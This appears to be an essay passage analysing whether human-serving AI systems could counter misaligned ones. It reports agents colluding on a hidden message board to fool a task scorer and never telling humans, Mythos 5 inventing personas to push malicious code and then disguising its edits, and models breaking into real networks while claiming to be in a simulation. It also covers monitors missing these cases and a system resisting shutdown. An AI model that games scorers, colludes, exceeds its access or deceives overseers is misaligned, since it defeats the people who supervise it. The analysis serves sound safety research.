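About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. The vast majority of those using the board at the height of the attack took part, so most of the 500 had probably stopped running by then or had not yet arrived, rather than refused to join.

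Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and their common aim was to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication useful. If so, AI systems can form a coalition without loyalty to each other or hostility to people.

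Even so, several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. One of them still had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed when other agents urged it to. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on others' work and found only a few explicit trades.

The cooperation was far from smooth. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents dividing up the work without being told to, but also getting in one another's way. One agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause and were blocking its work. The agents also had trouble identifying one another. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. They developed this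 way to trust one another within five days of the first message, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it", so it should continue. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack malicious and decided to take no part. Another carried on but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed this as manipulative, and the first obeyed.

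No agent is known to have told a human. The few that considered it gave up because they thought reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it. Some agents instead used the message board to raise their concerns with the group that was causing the problem.

These findings are less certain than the counts suggest. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Rare events, such as an agent refusing, are the easiest to miss.

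The attack is also limited evidence about rivals, because about 95 per cent of the agents were runs of a single internal research model and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million (0.99 to the power of 1,200). So either the agents were even less likely than that to report, or their decisions were not independent. Copies of one model that read the same messages will tend to make the same choice, so we may learn little more from the silence of 1,200 agents than from the silence of one or two.

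Copies may also find it easier to cooperate than rivals would. Wijk and colleagues saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, possibly because sender and reader were runs of the same or similar models. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of its training agents to work together. The agents were also hardly competing, since one could pass its task without making another fail. But systems with different owners and aims might want the same electricity, money or territory.

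Nevertheless, the attack is a reason not to count each running copy as a separate check on the others. Agents with separate tasks formed a coalition within days without being told to, and those with misgivings mostly kept quiet. Agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, so this behavior is not unique to OpenAI's agents. None of this shows whether one company's agents would join another's against people. To find out, researchers could put agents from several developers in a contest that only one could win, give them a chance to cheat together, and reward any agent that reported the others.

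### What one human-serving member changes

A system that refuses to join a coalition deprives it of only that system's own capability. That would be a tenth of the total with ten equal systems, but almost nothing in an attack by 700 agents. The agent that stayed out of the Hugging Face attack did nothing wrong, but its refusal made no visible difference.

If one agent had told staff about the main message board when it was set up on 8 July, they could have had about two days to prevent the attack. The agents began the attack on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. An agent's warning would still have had to reach someone who understood it. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what was going on.

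The risk of meeting an informer might also stop a plot before it begins. Suppose any six of the ten systems could seize people's property, worth 100 units, even if the other four resisted. Each of the six would gain about 17 units if the plot succeeded and lose 10 if someone revealed it. The system that starts the plot has to recruit five of the other nine. It cannot tell which of them are human-serving, so it chooses at random, and any human-serving system it approaches will tell people.

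| Human-serving systems among the other nine | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 5% |

With these gains and losses, the plot is worth starting only if its chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. It is barely worthwhile with one human-serving system and not worthwhile with two. If each plotter stood to lose all of its 100 units, for example because people would shut it down permanently, the chance of success would have to be above 86 per cent, and one human-serving system would be enough to deter the plot.

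A few human-serving systems might therefore prevent a coalition they could never defeat in a fight, by reporting it to people, but only if the plotters cannot identify them. If the plotters could read one another's code, they could find the informers and exclude them. If they could agree without exchanging messages, the informers would have nothing to report. People would also have to be strong enough to stop the plot once they knew about it, or the plotters would have no reason to fear exposure. Two human-serving systems are a better safeguard than one only if they are unlikely to fail together, which is doubtful if both come from the same training.

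## Counting the systems that reliably act for people

The ten-system example takes *n*, the number of systems that act for people, as given. In practice, someone has to decide which systems to count, usually from outside the companies that built them and before any conflict begins. They could misjudge one system, or all ten for the same reason.

### What a system has to do to count

Suppose an electricity company runs an AI system that defends its power grid against intruders. The company paid for the system and has the legal right to switch it off, but neither fact determines which side the system would take in a conflict. Likewise, all the systems in the ten-system example have owners, even when *n* is 0.

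The company can rely on its system only if the system would keep defending the grid when it had most to gain by changing sides. That might be during a major attack, when the system's choice could decide the outcome and nobody could retrain it afterwards. It might be at night, or after the attack has cut off the staff who monitor the system. The attacker might also offer the system something in return for overlooking an intrusion, for example extra computing power.

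An aligned system would turn the offer down because it wants the grid to be safe. A controlled system might want to accept, so the company must be able to detect and stop the betrayal before it does serious damage.

In an essay on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith considers an AI system to have "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives, interfering with its own training or acquiring resources without permission. Helping other AI systems do such things also counts, so a grid system that only left access open to an intruding AI would have gone rogue too. Testers can look for this behaviour more easily than for motives, but a system that has never done any of it may not have had a good opportunity.

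### Which humans a system serves

A system that passes all these tests may still serve a dictator, so the count depends on whose safety we are considering. Suppose seven of the ten systems are human-serving, but four of those seven obey a ruler who wants to conquer the neighbouring countries. The neighbours can rely on at most three systems. The other four are at least as dangerous to them as misaligned systems would be, and the ruler's own subjects may be no safer.

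A system that helps whoever is using it raises a similar problem. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in one set of tests, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the public version. Still, the same willingness to help makes a system useful both to the electricity company and to someone who wants to break into the grid.

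Zuckerberg's proposal to give billions of people their own agents deals with this problem better than leaving a few systems under a few owners, because no ruler or company would command most of the agents. But the proposal would not itself make any of the agents reliable.

### Alignment and control need different evidence

To count a system as aligned, people need evidence about its goals. Testers can watch its behaviour in simulated situations, read the reasoning it writes as it works, and inspect it with interpretability tools. This evidence is all indirect and can mislead even the people who know the system best.

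In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during misconfigured cybersecurity exercises. It initially said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the targets were real. It also regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

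Evidence of control is mainly about people's defences. Testers can assume that a system is hostile and test whether monitors, access limits and shutdown procedures would stop it. Anthropic checked its monitors against the three incidents it had studied most closely. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The fault in the model's alignment therefore also disabled one of the controls, so it would be a mistake to treat alignment and control as independent safeguards.

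Developers rely on both kinds of evidence, though not equally. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they do, it thinks its other safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its case for safety would therefore be much weaker if the evidence of alignment were wrong.

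Control may also fail as systems become more capable. Supervisors will find it harder to follow what a system is doing, and Anthropic already says that its monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance. People also tend to give more capable systems more to do. Carlsmith observes that an AI system can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it does most of the security work, and can coerce people more easily if it runs the police and the army. Yet people would have to give a system such power if they wanted it to defend them. If the electricity company isolated its system completely, it could control the system very well, but the system could not protect the grid.

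Carlsmith makes a related distinction between solving the alignment problem and "handling" it. People who handle it build superintelligent systems and avoid disaster, but can safely use those systems only for limited tasks, such as research in mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. Such a system may be fully controlled but add little to a balance of power. Suppose three equally strong systems serve people, but people can safely use only a fifth of what one of them can do. They then have the strength of 2.2 systems on their side instead of 3.

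Alignment can also lapse, because a developer may succeed with one system and fail with a more capable successor. Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem does not require success to last. A count of the systems that act for people therefore holds only for particular models at a particular time, and people need to repeat it whenever developers replace or retrain those models.

### Why several systems might fail together

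A correlated failure occurs when several systems go wrong for the same reason, such as a shared training method. Some AI safety researchers expect the most powerful systems to be so alike that either nearly all will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned.

They argue that because training a leading AI system costs far more than running a copy of it, most organisations will buy access to an existing system. The few that train their own, perhaps governments that don't trust foreign technology, will probably copy a method that has already worked, since a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers also use their current systems to help build the next ones, which could pass on a hidden flaw. Less careful developers might later try something different, but by then the leaders' systems would be much stronger.

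If this is right, LeCun's contest between smart AI police and a rogue AI system will rarely happen, because the police will have had much the same training as the rogue. But an optimist could use the same argument to conclude that if developers align the first powerful system properly, most of the others will be aligned as well.

Critics reply that systems can share a design without sharing aims. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs by fine-tuning them, or training them further on narrower data. A model fine-tuned to sell insurance might develop different aims from one fine-tuned to run a laboratory, and a careless or malicious developer might turn an aligned model into a misaligned one. Defenders of the argument answer that fine-tuning a very general model mostly changes which task it does, not whether it is trying to do what people want. The two sides disagree about when a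 system acquires its aims, and nobody has settled this for systems powerful enough to matter here.

They also disagree about whether misaligned systems would share the same wrong aims. If failed training leaves a system with roughly random aims, ten failures would produce ten different sets, and the systems would have reasons to obstruct one another. But training might instead leave systems with a simple substitute for what the developers wanted, such as making money or getting a high score, and similar training would then produce similar substitutes. Even so, two systems that each want money for themselves are rivals. A correlated failure reduces the number of systems on people's side, but the others won't necessarily work together.

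Military history gives some reason to think that competition could make AI developers' systems more alike. Rival air forces have usually flown fairly similar fighter planes, because each side copies what works and retires what doesn't. Very different designs have met in battle mainly when distant societies first came into contact. Similarity among AI systems would weaken the argument of a sceptic who treats ten competing developers as ten separate chances of success.

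### How much shared failure changes the count

Suppose each of the ten systems has a 70 per cent chance of being human-serving, and people need a majority of at least six. (The required share might actually be higher or lower.) On average, seven systems will be human-serving, whether or not their failures are related.

If the systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are human-serving is C(10, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems from ten. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 10 gives about an 85 per cent chance that a majority are human-serving. If all ten succeed or fail together, either all of them are human-serving or none are, and the chance of a majority falls to 70 per cent.

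The table also covers two intermediate cases, in which groups of developers share a method and the systems in each group succeed or fail together.

| How failures are related | Majority, if each system has a 70% chance | Majority, if each has a 40% chance | No human-serving system, at 70% | No human-serving system, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 85% | 17% | Under 0.001% | 0.6% |
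| Groups of four, three and three | 78% | 35% | 3% | 22% |
| Two groups of five | 49% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| All ten together | 70% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Diversity among developers makes a majority more likely if each system has a 70 per cent chance of success, and less likely if each has a 40 per cent chance. At 40 per cent, ten independent attempts will rarely produce six successes, so people have a better chance if all ten systems succeed or fail together. A little diversity can also be worse than none. With two independent groups of five at 70 per cent, people get a majority only if both groups succeed. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if all ten systems succeed or fail together.

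The case for diversity is much stronger if people need only one or two human-serving systems, perhaps to report a plot by the others. If each of ten systems independently has a 40 per cent chance of serving people, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent. If either all ten serve people or none do, that chance is only 40 per cent.

Diversity helps less, and can do harm, if it leads developers to use less reliable methods. If ten developers work independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of building a system that reliably acts for people, the chance that a majority of the systems do so is 85 per cent. If all ten copy one method with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance of a majority is 80 per cent. But if working separately lowers each developer's chance to 60 per cent, the chance of a majority drops to 63 per cent, and copying the better method is clearly safer. A government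 that wanted a protective balance would therefore have reason to support different approaches to alignment, but less reason to welcome every new developer.

Separate companies and separate methods don't guarantee independence either, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard for everyone. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that it is easy and a one-third chance that it is hard. Each developer has a 90 per cent chance of success if it is easy and a 30 per cent chance if it is hard, so each developer's overall chance is still 70 per cent. The chance of at least six successes is about 68 per cent, slightly worse than if all ten shared a single method. Anyone unsure how hard alignment is therefore can't rely on the 85 per cent figure, even if the ten developers share no code.

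### What recent models did when they had the chance

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so as to measure what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* gives figures for the 122 runs, from which we can work out how the failures were distributed:

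| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used accounts in their names to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

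The models failed at very different rates, about 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that leading systems will not all be equally reliable. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. So systems can also fail together because one leads the others astray, even if their training was sound.

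AISI urges caution about these results. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive people on the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

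Anthropic's own incidents are more informative about motives. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, involving four different Claude models, in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems without authorisation. It blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

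The models differed in how they responded to new evidence. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When they told it that no outside observer would see its answers, it was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays. Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company and assumed that it had permission, but it attacked much less often in replays that suggested otherwise.

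These models were not trying to take power. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents, although it has not yet analysed the transcripts from AISI, in which an agent did try to disguise what it had done. Even if Mythos 5 was not seeking power, it would be a poor choice to defend the electricity grid, because it might stay loyal to the company and still attack a hospital's computers after persuading itself that they were part of an exercise.

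Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 has the best score so far on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated situations, and is much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits people set for it.

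But a better score has not lowered the estimated risk. In early September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and outsiders have had limited means of checking it. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed the company's argument using only its internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact it, but redacted nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. METR has also agreed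 to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, which should produce stronger evidence.

### What tests leave unknown about a real conflict

The five models with no recorded failures in AISI's test had only 44 runs between them. As a rule of thumb, if a system has no failures in *N* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. For these 44 runs combined, that limit is almost 7 per cent. A developer would need around 3,000 clean runs to be fairly confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000, and that confidence would apply only to situations like the ones it tested.

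A conflict between AI systems would put them in many other situations. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks found no sign of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added such an exercise. But an intelligent opponent would look for situations the developers had not tested, so a system that fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary situations might fail every time against an opponent who knew how to trigger the failure. If several systems shared the weakness, the opponent could exploit it in all of them.

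Testers also struggle to make the stakes seem real. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in reality. A Schemer, by contrast, would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their behaviour could change suddenly as they become more capable.

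These incidents also don't show how a system would respond to a tempting offer from a rival. The closest thing developers routinely test is resistance to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the system reads. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 at least about as resistant as Opus 5 on every such test it reported. But a system that ignores a stranger's hidden instructions might still accept a bargain that served its own aims. Testers could make it a pretend offer, though a capable system might well guess that the offer wasn't real.

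Because of these gaps, a range for *n* is better than a single number. Suppose people could control two of the ten systems even if those two were hostile, four others have passed alignment tests but have no such controls, and the last four are openly misaligned. Then *n* is 6 if the tests are sound, but only 2 if all four systems passed because the tests have the same blind spot.

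## Working out the share needed in an even contest

Suppose testers conclude that between two and six of the ten systems serve people. Whether that is enough to protect people depends on the required share, which is easiest to work out for an even contest. In an even contest, every unit of capability is equally useful and attacking is no easier than defending.

Most of the mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, who asked how much a coalition can secure if it contains a given fraction of the players in a competition. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied her answer to the long-run future. He suggested that if people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the rest, people might hope to get at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources.

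### A competition for a fixed total

In Taylor's model, *N* players compete for shares of a fixed total, which counts as 1. Each player chooses an action from the same list. Let *a* stand for everyone's choices taken together, and *x* for some fact about the world that nobody knows when choosing. Player *i* then receives the share *s*(*i*, *x*, *a*), and the shares obey three rules:

- No share is negative.
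- The *N* shares add up to 1, so Taylor calls this a unit-sum game.
- The game is symmetric, meaning that any two players would get the same result if they were in each other's place.

To put the last rule in symbols, let *p* be any reshuffling of the players, and let *a*′ be the choices in which each player *j* does what player *p*(*j*) did in *a*. Symmetry requires that *s*(*i*, *x*, *a*′) = *s*(*p*(*i*), *x*, *a*). For example, if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and nobody else's share changes.

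Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, warns against a similar-looking version of this formula in a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. With three or more players, their version forces everyone to receive the same payoff, so in a unit-sum game each player would always get 1/*N* and have nothing to compete for.

Ham also describes a looser kind of fairness. A player at a table of three might not mind if everyone moved round one seat, but might mind if the other two swapped places. Taylor's model excludes games like this, so it leaves out any advantage that an AI system gets from being close to a particular ally, enemy or power station.

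A coalition's policy gives the probability of each combination of actions its members might take. The members can coordinate in secret, for example by all following one hidden coin toss. Separate coalitions make their random choices independently.

### Why a minority has no general guarantee

Taylor's theorem about minorities is discouraging. For any number of players and any fraction ε, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can expect at least 1 − ε of the total, leaving the other players at most ε.

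One example of such a game is enough to prove it. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to *k*, and those who picked the most popular number divide the total equally. In a tie, the lowest of the tied numbers wins. A majority coalition secretly draws a number at random, and all its members pick it, so their number always wins.

An outsider has a 1/*k* chance of picking the same number. An outsider who does gets less than 2/*N*, because more than half of the players split the total. There are fewer than *N*/2 outsiders, so their combined expected share is less than *N*/2 × 1/*k* × 2/*N* = 1/*k*. This is below any given ε if *k* is large enough.

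Suppose six of the ten systems form the coalition and there are 100 numbers. The other four do best by picking four different numbers. There is then a 4 per cent chance that one of them is right, in which case that system gets a seventh of the total. So the four have 40 per cent of the capability, but their combined expected share is only about 0.6 per cent of the total.

A minority doesn't always do badly. In a game where each of ten players gets a tenth of the total whatever anyone does, four players together get 40 per cent. But if four of ten AI systems serve people, we can't tell from their number alone whether they can protect people. We would also need to know what kind of contest they were in.

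The majority succeeds only if it keeps its number secret. If one of the six told the other four, all ten would pick that number and the four would get their 40 per cent. An informer inside a hostile coalition can therefore be worth much more than its own capability, as it was when the ten systems plotted to take people's property.

The share needed also depends on coordination. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which three players each choose "one" or "two". If exactly two of them match, the odd player pays 1 to each of the others. Two allies who follow the same secret coin toss take 1 from the third player on average, because that player matches them half the time and pays 2 otherwise. If the allies have to choose independently, they gain nothing. If they agree on "one" in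 advance, the third player can choose "one" too, and if each tosses a separate coin, they often fail to match each other.

In some contests, the allies don't need a secret. Buck and colleagues also study a variant in which the odd player collects 1 from each of the other two. If the allies make different choices, the third player must match one of them and pay 1 to the other. The allies therefore gain 1 in total, even if the third player knows what they will do.

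### What a large majority can secure

Taylor's other theorem gives large majorities a guarantee. Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is any whole number greater than 1. If it knows the opponents' policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* is.

The proof works by copying. Suppose there are *m* opponents. They make up at most 1/*k* of the players, so the coalition has enough members to form *k* − 1 groups of *m*, possibly with some left over.

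1. Each group draws its actions from the opponents' policy, independently of the other groups. Any leftover members can do what they like.
2. Each group now behaves, in terms of probabilities, exactly as the opponents do. Because the game is symmetric, the group and the opponents must expect the same share.
3. The *k* − 1 groups and the opponents therefore have *k* equal expected shares. These add up to at most 1, so the opponents can expect at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets everything else.

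If nine of the ten systems serve people and one is misaligned, then *k* is 10. The nine copy the misaligned system's policy, so each of the ten has an expected share of 10 per cent of the total, and the nine together have 90 per cent. The table gives the results for smaller majorities when all the misaligned systems act as one coalition.

| Human-serving systems | Misaligned systems | Copying groups | Left over | Share that copying secures |
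|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 groups of one | 0 | 90% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 groups of two | 0 | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 2 groups of three | 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 group of four | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 group of five | 0 | 50% |
| 4 or fewer | 6 or more | None | – | Nothing |

Increasing the number of human-serving systems from four to five raises the secured share from zero to half. Adding a sixth does not raise it further, because one extra system is too few to form another group.

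An example from Taylor's earlier essay, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, helps explain why the coalition doesn't need to know *x*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. People can buy 90 panels, and a misaligned system can buy 10 and chooses 6 green-absorbing and 4 blue-absorbing ones. If people buy in the same proportions, 54 green and 36 blue, they get 90 per cent of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. If they buy only green panels and the sun turns blue, they get none.

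Taylor argues that the same method works for other questions people may be unsure about, such as how much to value the distant future or which parts of the universe to settle. People could avoid falling behind without answering these questions first.

The method assumes that the opponents know no more about *x* than the coalition does. Suppose the misaligned system secretly learned that the sun would turn blue and bought 10 blue-absorbing panels, while people still bought 54 green and 36 blue. People would get 36 of the 46 units of energy, or about 78 per cent instead of 90.

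To know the opponents' policy, the coalition needs to know only how likely they are to take each action, not which action they will take. In a finite game with no unknown *x*, it doesn't need to know even this, because a theorem of John von Neumann about two-sided games implies that the coalition has a single policy that secures the same share against every policy the opponents might choose. But the coalition would have to work out that policy itself, which might be very hard.

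### A majority that gets less than its share

In the table, six systems out of ten can be sure of only half the total. Even a better strategy than copying can't always get them 60 per cent, as a simple game with colours shows.

Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1, and those who chose the less popular colour divide the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.

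Suppose two players are allies and make different choices, one red and one blue. The other three, who are also working together, have two kinds of reply:

- If all three choose blue, four players have chosen blue and one red. The ally who chose red collects 4 and the other ally pays 1, so the allies gain 3 and the three lose 3.
- If two choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay 1 each, and each of the two red players gets 1.5. The allies gain 1.5 and lose 1, so they are 0.5 ahead and the three are 0.5 behind.

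Swapping the colours changes nothing, so the majority loses at least 0.5 in total, even if it sees the allies' choices before making its own. To turn this into a unit-sum game, we add 1 to each player's result and divide by 5. The three players in the majority, who make up 60 per cent of the players, can then get at most (−0.5 + 3)/5 = 0.5, or 50 per cent of the value.

The same idea works for other numbers. After the rescaling, the losers get nothing and the winners divide the whole total equally. Suppose there are *m* opponents and *m* colours, each opponent chooses a different colour, and the least popular colour wins, with all tied colours winning together. Each winning colour then has exactly one opponent among its players. If a winning colour has *c* players, the opponents get 1/*c* of the total, and *c* is at most *N*/*m*.

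With ten players and four opponents, *c* is at most 2, so the opponents get at least half. With three opponents, *c* is at most 3, so they get at least a third. These shares equal the limits in the table, so no strategy could improve on Taylor's guarantee in every symmetric game.

The colour game is rather artificial, since it rewards players for doing what few others do. Some real advantages work this way. A trick for beating the stock market, for example, earns the most when few traders know it. Competition for land or electricity usually doesn't work this way, and a majority might well get its full share there.

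The majority might not stay united. When the three players split two and one, one of them gains 1.5 and the other two lose 1 each. The winner could agree to share with only one of the losers, which would leave those two 0.5 ahead together and the third with a loss of 1. Taylor's guarantee applies to the coalition as a whole, so it doesn't determine how human-serving systems that answer to different owners would divide what they won, or whether they would stay together.

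### The strategy-stealing assumption

Taylor's theorems apply to any contest that obeys her rules, so to apply them to the future we need a reason to think people and misaligned systems would be in such a contest. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence".

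If this is true, people with 99 per cent of resources can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI, which has the other 1 per cent. Each group should end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

The name comes from an old argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that was sure to win. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. "Stealing" here only means using a strategy that the other player could have used.

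Christiano calls influence "flexible" if people can decide later how to use it. He thinks this is important because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, a misaligned system whose only goal is to find prime numbers could buy a valley and fill it with computers that search for them. People would gain little by building the same machines, but they could buy a similar valley and let their descendants decide how to use it.

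The assumption is most plausible for strategies that gather resources. As Christiano puts it, an aligned system can do exactly what an unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". It is less plausible for strategies that depend on other people, such as gaining influence by working mainly with those who share one's values. Others can copy that strategy only if their own values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy a majority.

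Rules can also favour one side. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure procedures allow manoeuvres that help one set of values but not another. The other side may have no equivalent, and might have to set up a different parliament. He isn't sure that it could copy the first side even then.

He also argues that the total is roughly fixed, as Taylor's theorem requires. Civilisation's eventual achievements depend mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Moving faster might bring forward the settlement of space by decades, which hardly matters when astronomical changes take billions of years. Present decisions would therefore mainly affect whose preferences count, with extinction as the main exception.

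Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough for people to reason as if it were, and then consider each possible failure separately. He finds this useful because it gives researchers a more modest target. They need to build an AI system that lets people compete for influence as well as an unaligned system could, rather than one that already knows what a good future looks like.

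Many of his readers were unconvinced that it is close enough. In a poll included in the essay, 23 readers gave a probability that he is right. The median was 28 per cent, and only four answered above 50 per cent. A poll of so few volunteers proves little, but people should hesitate to treat the assumption as established merely because it has a theorem behind it. The theorem shows what follows from symmetry, and the disagreement is over how symmetric the real contest would be.

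Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep at least that share. But he was unsure how they would reach that starting point. He worried most about futures in which developers fail to solve alignment but deploy their systems anyway, and those systems get most of the resources.

### Whether a correctable system could keep up

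Strategy-stealing works only if people's AI systems can find strategies as good as an unaligned system's. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, who writes often about AI safety, doubted that such systems could do this and still let people correct them.

Christiano hopes for systems that would serve their users' short-term preferences, including the preference for being able to correct the systems. Dai pointed out that users make mistakes about what will help them in the long run. A system that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely, especially if unaligned systems are ready to exploit the mistakes. A user might also never ask for a subtle strategy because they can't understand it.

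Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A weak player may know that the opponent is reaching better positions but still not know a good move to make. The only remedy is to let another program make all the decisions and play to win.

Christiano replied that he expected the aligned system to use whatever procedure the unaligned one had used to find its strategy, rather than watch the unaligned one and imitate it. He also had broader preferences in mind than Dai supposed. Instead of asking the system to start a car company, a user might ask it to make money and ensure that the user stayed in control of the company and its profits. Even if the system knew nothing else about the user, it could look for plans useful for many different long-term goals.

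This answers part of the objection, because a system with such a broad instruction can make plans its user would never have thought of. But the user still has to decide whether to let it carry them out. Suppose a misaligned system starts buying small companies that make industrial valves, and the electricity company's own system recommends doing the same. The staff may fall behind if they refuse to act until they understand why, but if they approve whatever the system recommends, they are relying entirely on it being aligned.

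A possible middle course is for people to evaluate actions they cannot understand, with help from other AI systems. Dai distinguished these from actions that people can understand. He thought Christiano had the first kind in mind, since a system limited to plans that people understand could not match a superhuman strategy. The staff might ask several assistants to look for ways the purchases could harm the company, even if the staff could not follow every step of the reasoning. This would work only if the assistants did not share the adviser's faults.

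Dai also worried about what "preferences" meant. Christiano explained that he meant what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say at the time. Dai objected that a system might then resist someone trying to switch it off, believing the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that correctability would depend on what people would prefer on reflection, but added that developers might want to enforce it in all cases as a precaution.

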